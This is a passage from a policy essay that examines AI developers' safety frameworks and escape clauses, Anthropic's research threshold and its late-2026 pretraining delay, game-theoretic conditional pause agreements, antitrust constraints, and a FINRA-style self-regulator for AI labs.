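| Anthropic | A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
| OpenAI | A rival develops or releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own, if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival |
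| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | It may not adopt its own |

OpenAI starts with strong safeguards and may weaken them. Anthropic's old escape clause worked the same way, but Anthropic now starts lower and promises to do more if others do. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8 and a careless rival releases a dangerous model at 4. OpenAI could then drop to 5 if this added little to the overall risk. Under Anthropic's second clause, the same rival would release Anthropic from its promise to match the others, because the promise applies only if all of them are careful.

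Two developers that both adopted Anthropic's second clause could also wait for each other indefinitely. Each would strengthen its safeguards if it saw the other do so, but neither would have promised to move first. Each would need to know what the other was doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which clause applies.

### The case for promising less

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged in February that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

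In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three more practical reasons. First, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Second, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the strictest security standard described by the research institute RAND, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

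Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, because relying on the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each new model added little risk even when it added a lot. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, but the Risk Reports and Roadmap made them more positive.

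Williams and Freund still believe the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, such a release would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps a regulator's attention. It would attract less if Anthropic published a Risk Report admitting that the danger was too high but defending the release anyway. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may also treat its retreat as permission to weaken their own commitments. If collective action is the real problem, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. In the meantime, it could have made modest unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

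The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the broken promise itself, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Withdrawing a promise also weakens adherence signalling, because outsiders learn less from a company's next promise if it withdrew the last one once it became harder to keep.

The collective action problem is real, because a firm that shows restraint alone hurts itself, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic argues that the public would lose as well, because a less careful company would take Anthropic's place. That argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will pause.

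### The research threshold

Anthropic's research threshold is meant to identify when AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically. One way to meet it is for AI to progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase. Suppose computing power and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for an overall gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At twice that rate, one year would bring two normal years of progress, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

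Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than double. METR, the non-profit evaluator, reviewed the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In the example above, that factor would mean progress of about 76 times a year, compared with 81 for a full doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

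Outsiders can't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the redactions leave the public relying on a summary.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The day before, it had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a trend it expects. Waiting for proof would have meant deciding after the research had sped up. But Zinner notes that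 in the prospectus Anthropic does not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects.

Meeting the threshold called for the company plans in the last row of the first table, and for an outside review of any Risk Report whose public version leaves out too much for readers to judge. It did not automatically require a pause. The two clauses that can force a delay depend on rivals. One applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and the other only if there is strong evidence that all competitors are careful. Anthropic has not said that either condition was met.

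### The November delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this and other steps as a voluntary start on rules he wants Congress to pass. No safety incident had prompted the delay, which would give Anthropic time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended.

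Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. This pause would last until the company had better internal systems for flagging harm, according to *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (WORLD, 2026).

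Under these measures, customers can still use Anthropic's existing models, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. A pause in general release also does not stop Anthropic from using unreleased models itself, although the research threshold is about that kind of use. To address this, Amodei offered a separate experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. He suggested that a law might begin with 60 to 90 days.

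In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the offer hopelessly small and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI would reach dangerous levels after six more generations of models, in which case the waiting periods would add only 84 days in total. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China.

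In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. Outsiders could then find faults before the model passed them on. Anthropic's release pause instead keeps its most advanced models where few outsiders can study them. But releasing a model also gives criminals access to it, so Patel's proposal is better suited to addressing faults in a model's behaviour than the risks of its dangerous knowledge.

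The delay shows that Anthropic could sustain some restraint on its own, nine months after it stopped promising any. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's collective action argument was about pauses that last until safeguards are ready, and a short delay is little evidence of whether it could sustain one of those.

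The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, Nolan reported. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and followed a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the rise gives no support to the idea that shareholders will always penalise a developer for slowing down.

### A race to the top?

Amodei has long argued that a careful company at the front of the industry can start a "race to the top". He writes that when new employees chose Anthropic for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. He accepts that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up everyone else.

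The strongest evidence for Amodei's view is that safety frameworks spread from Anthropic to its rivals and then into law. Some companies also added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. He also notes that the White House accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

Rivals that copied an expensive delay are harder to find. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for the ability to slow development, which Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) urged companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within hours, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). Trent suspects that the proposal mainly protects the companies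 already in front.

After Anthropic's announcement, Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked on 1 December whether anyone else would slow down. The next day Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that OpenAI also wanted to pace development, but that is not a delay with set dates. OpenAI had paused training once before, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced it to. That pause followed a security failure at OpenAI itself, so it is not evidence that a competitor's good example leads a developer to slow down. A few days in early December are also too short to judge whether rivals will follow Anthropic.

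Anthropic's own record is mixed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into one race towards safer practices and another towards superintelligence, and that the safety standard it aims for is still "woefully inadequate".

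Companies seem most willing to copy practices that are inexpensive and easy for outsiders to see, such as a framework or a filter, which a job applicant can mention in an interview. A delay reduces revenue, and a rival that doesn't delay may gain customers. Amodei seems to accept that setting an example is not enough, since he asks for a law that would limit every frontier developer's speed.

### A promise that waits for enough signatures

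Even without a law, developers could try to reduce the risk of acting alone. An ISDA protocol changes a contract only when both parties to the contract have signed the protocol. Developers could similarly sign a promise to delay that takes effect only once a set number of them have signed.

Suppose there are six developers of equal size. A developer that delays loses business worth 3 but makes everyone safer, which is worth 1 to each of the six.

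| Number that delay | Payoff to each that delays | Payoff to each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | – |

If the promise needs all six signatures, signing it is safe because it takes effect only when the last developer signs. That developer chooses between a payoff of 0 for everyone and 3 for everyone. If the promise needs only five signatures, each developer would prefer to be the one left out. Once five have signed, the sixth gets 5 by staying out and only 3 by joining, so all six may hold back and hope that the others sign. A promise that took effect with three signatures would gain its signatories nothing.

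Persuading AI developers to promise delays would be harder than persuading firms to adopt ISDA's LIBOR protocol. A developer that refuses to delay keeps its customers and still benefits from the safety that other developers' delays provide, much like the asset managers that resisted the stay protocol.

The promise also fails if one large developer stays out. Suppose the largest developer's delay is worth 3 to each developer, and each of the other five delays is worth only 0.6. If only the five smaller developers delay, each gets a safety benefit of 5 × 0.6 = 3, which just covers its costs. If the large developer also takes customers worth 1 from each of them, each loses 1 overall. The promise could name the large developer as a required signatory, but that developer could then block the agreement or demand concessions for signing.

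Secret breaches can also undermine the agreement. If all six equal developers sign but one secretly keeps training, it gets 5 instead of 3. The others start training again if they find out, and then everyone gets 0. With a probability of detection p, cheating yields 5 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 3 when p is below 40%. Suspicion alone can end the agreement. A developer that believes three of the others are cheating expects 3 − 3 = 0 from complying, so it has no reason to continue.

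A conditional promise about releases could rely on public information, because anyone can see whether a company has released a new model. Training happens inside a company's data centres, so a conditional promise about training would need inspectors or embedded evaluators at every company that signed.

### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without weighing their benefits. An article on the legal site Lawfare warns that a coordinated pause would fall into this category if a court considered it a restriction on output.

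The legal risk depends on how firmly an agreement commits its members. The article discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until they meet agreed safety thresholds. A company that chooses to pause has a better defence than one that is required to. Fixed triggers and penalties would make the agreement more effective but also increase the legal risk.

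Good intentions may not be a defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The court held that the society could not justify limiting competition by arguing that competition was harmful. Developers who say that racing makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

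Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of antitrust scrutiny also deters milder cooperation, such as joint safety tests and information sharing, even when the benefits are clear. Anthropic avoided this problem in November by acting alone. Developers that want to act together could first ask the Department of Justice for its view, as ISDA did before it opened the LIBOR protocol. ISDA's case was easier, though, because its protocol replaced an interest rate that was being phased out and did not limit what anyone sold.

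Private rules that restrict competition are safer from antitrust challenge when a law puts a public agency in charge of them. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power to supervise them.

### A FINRA for AI developers

Thomas proposes that AI developers regulate one another under government supervision, as American stockbrokers do through FINRA. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation with legal powers that ordinary trade associations lack.

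Membership is compulsory, so a brokerage cannot escape a costly rule by resigning. The SEC normally invites public comments before approving or rejecting a new rule. FINRA's staff inspect members and bring disciplinary cases before a panel. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

These powers would fix several weaknesses of the AI frameworks. A developer could no longer rewrite its own rules, and its American rivals would have to follow the same ones. Inspections would raise the chance of catching violations, and suspension could cost a company far more than California's $1 million fine. But a private body cannot use such powers without public review. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to consider the case.

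FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had compulsory membership and a public supervisor, but it still had a well-known failure in the 1990s. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as ⅛ or ⅜, for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. The gap between the best buying and selling prices in those stocks was therefore usually at least 25 cents. With a 25-cent gap, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth.

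When newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, dealers in several of the largest stocks suddenly began to use odd eighths. The Department of Justice sued 24 dealers in 1996 and settled with them. The SEC censured the NASD for failing to police its members, who had too much influence over it, and the NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. Two academics had exposed the pattern with price data, although the NASD's inspectors had access to the dealers' records. The industry's own supervisor did not expose the LIBOR problem either.

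A body for about a dozen AI developers would be easier to capture than FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms and could expel a typical one with little loss of fees. If one AI developer paid a third of its regulator's budget, punishing it would be much harder. Suspending that developer could also cut off millions of customers, so the developer might reasonably doubt that the regulator would ever do it. A few dominant companies could agree on rules that suit them, including expensive requirements that keep new competitors out. An independent majority on the board and a levy set by the government would reduce these dangers.

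Having few developers also has some advantages. Inspectors could know every company well, and each developer has reason to report a rival that gains from cheating. INPO worked with only a few dozen members, though they hardly competed with one another. An AI body would also have a harder technical job than FINRA, which can compare a broker's trades with the broker's records. The agency supervising the AI body would need enough expertise to notice when the developers had agreed on a weak test.

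Congress could not compel Chinese developers to join an American body. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The body could impose a six-week delay on all its members without giving up that lead, but a two-year delay would be longer than the lead and would raise the same problem as the large developer that refused to sign.
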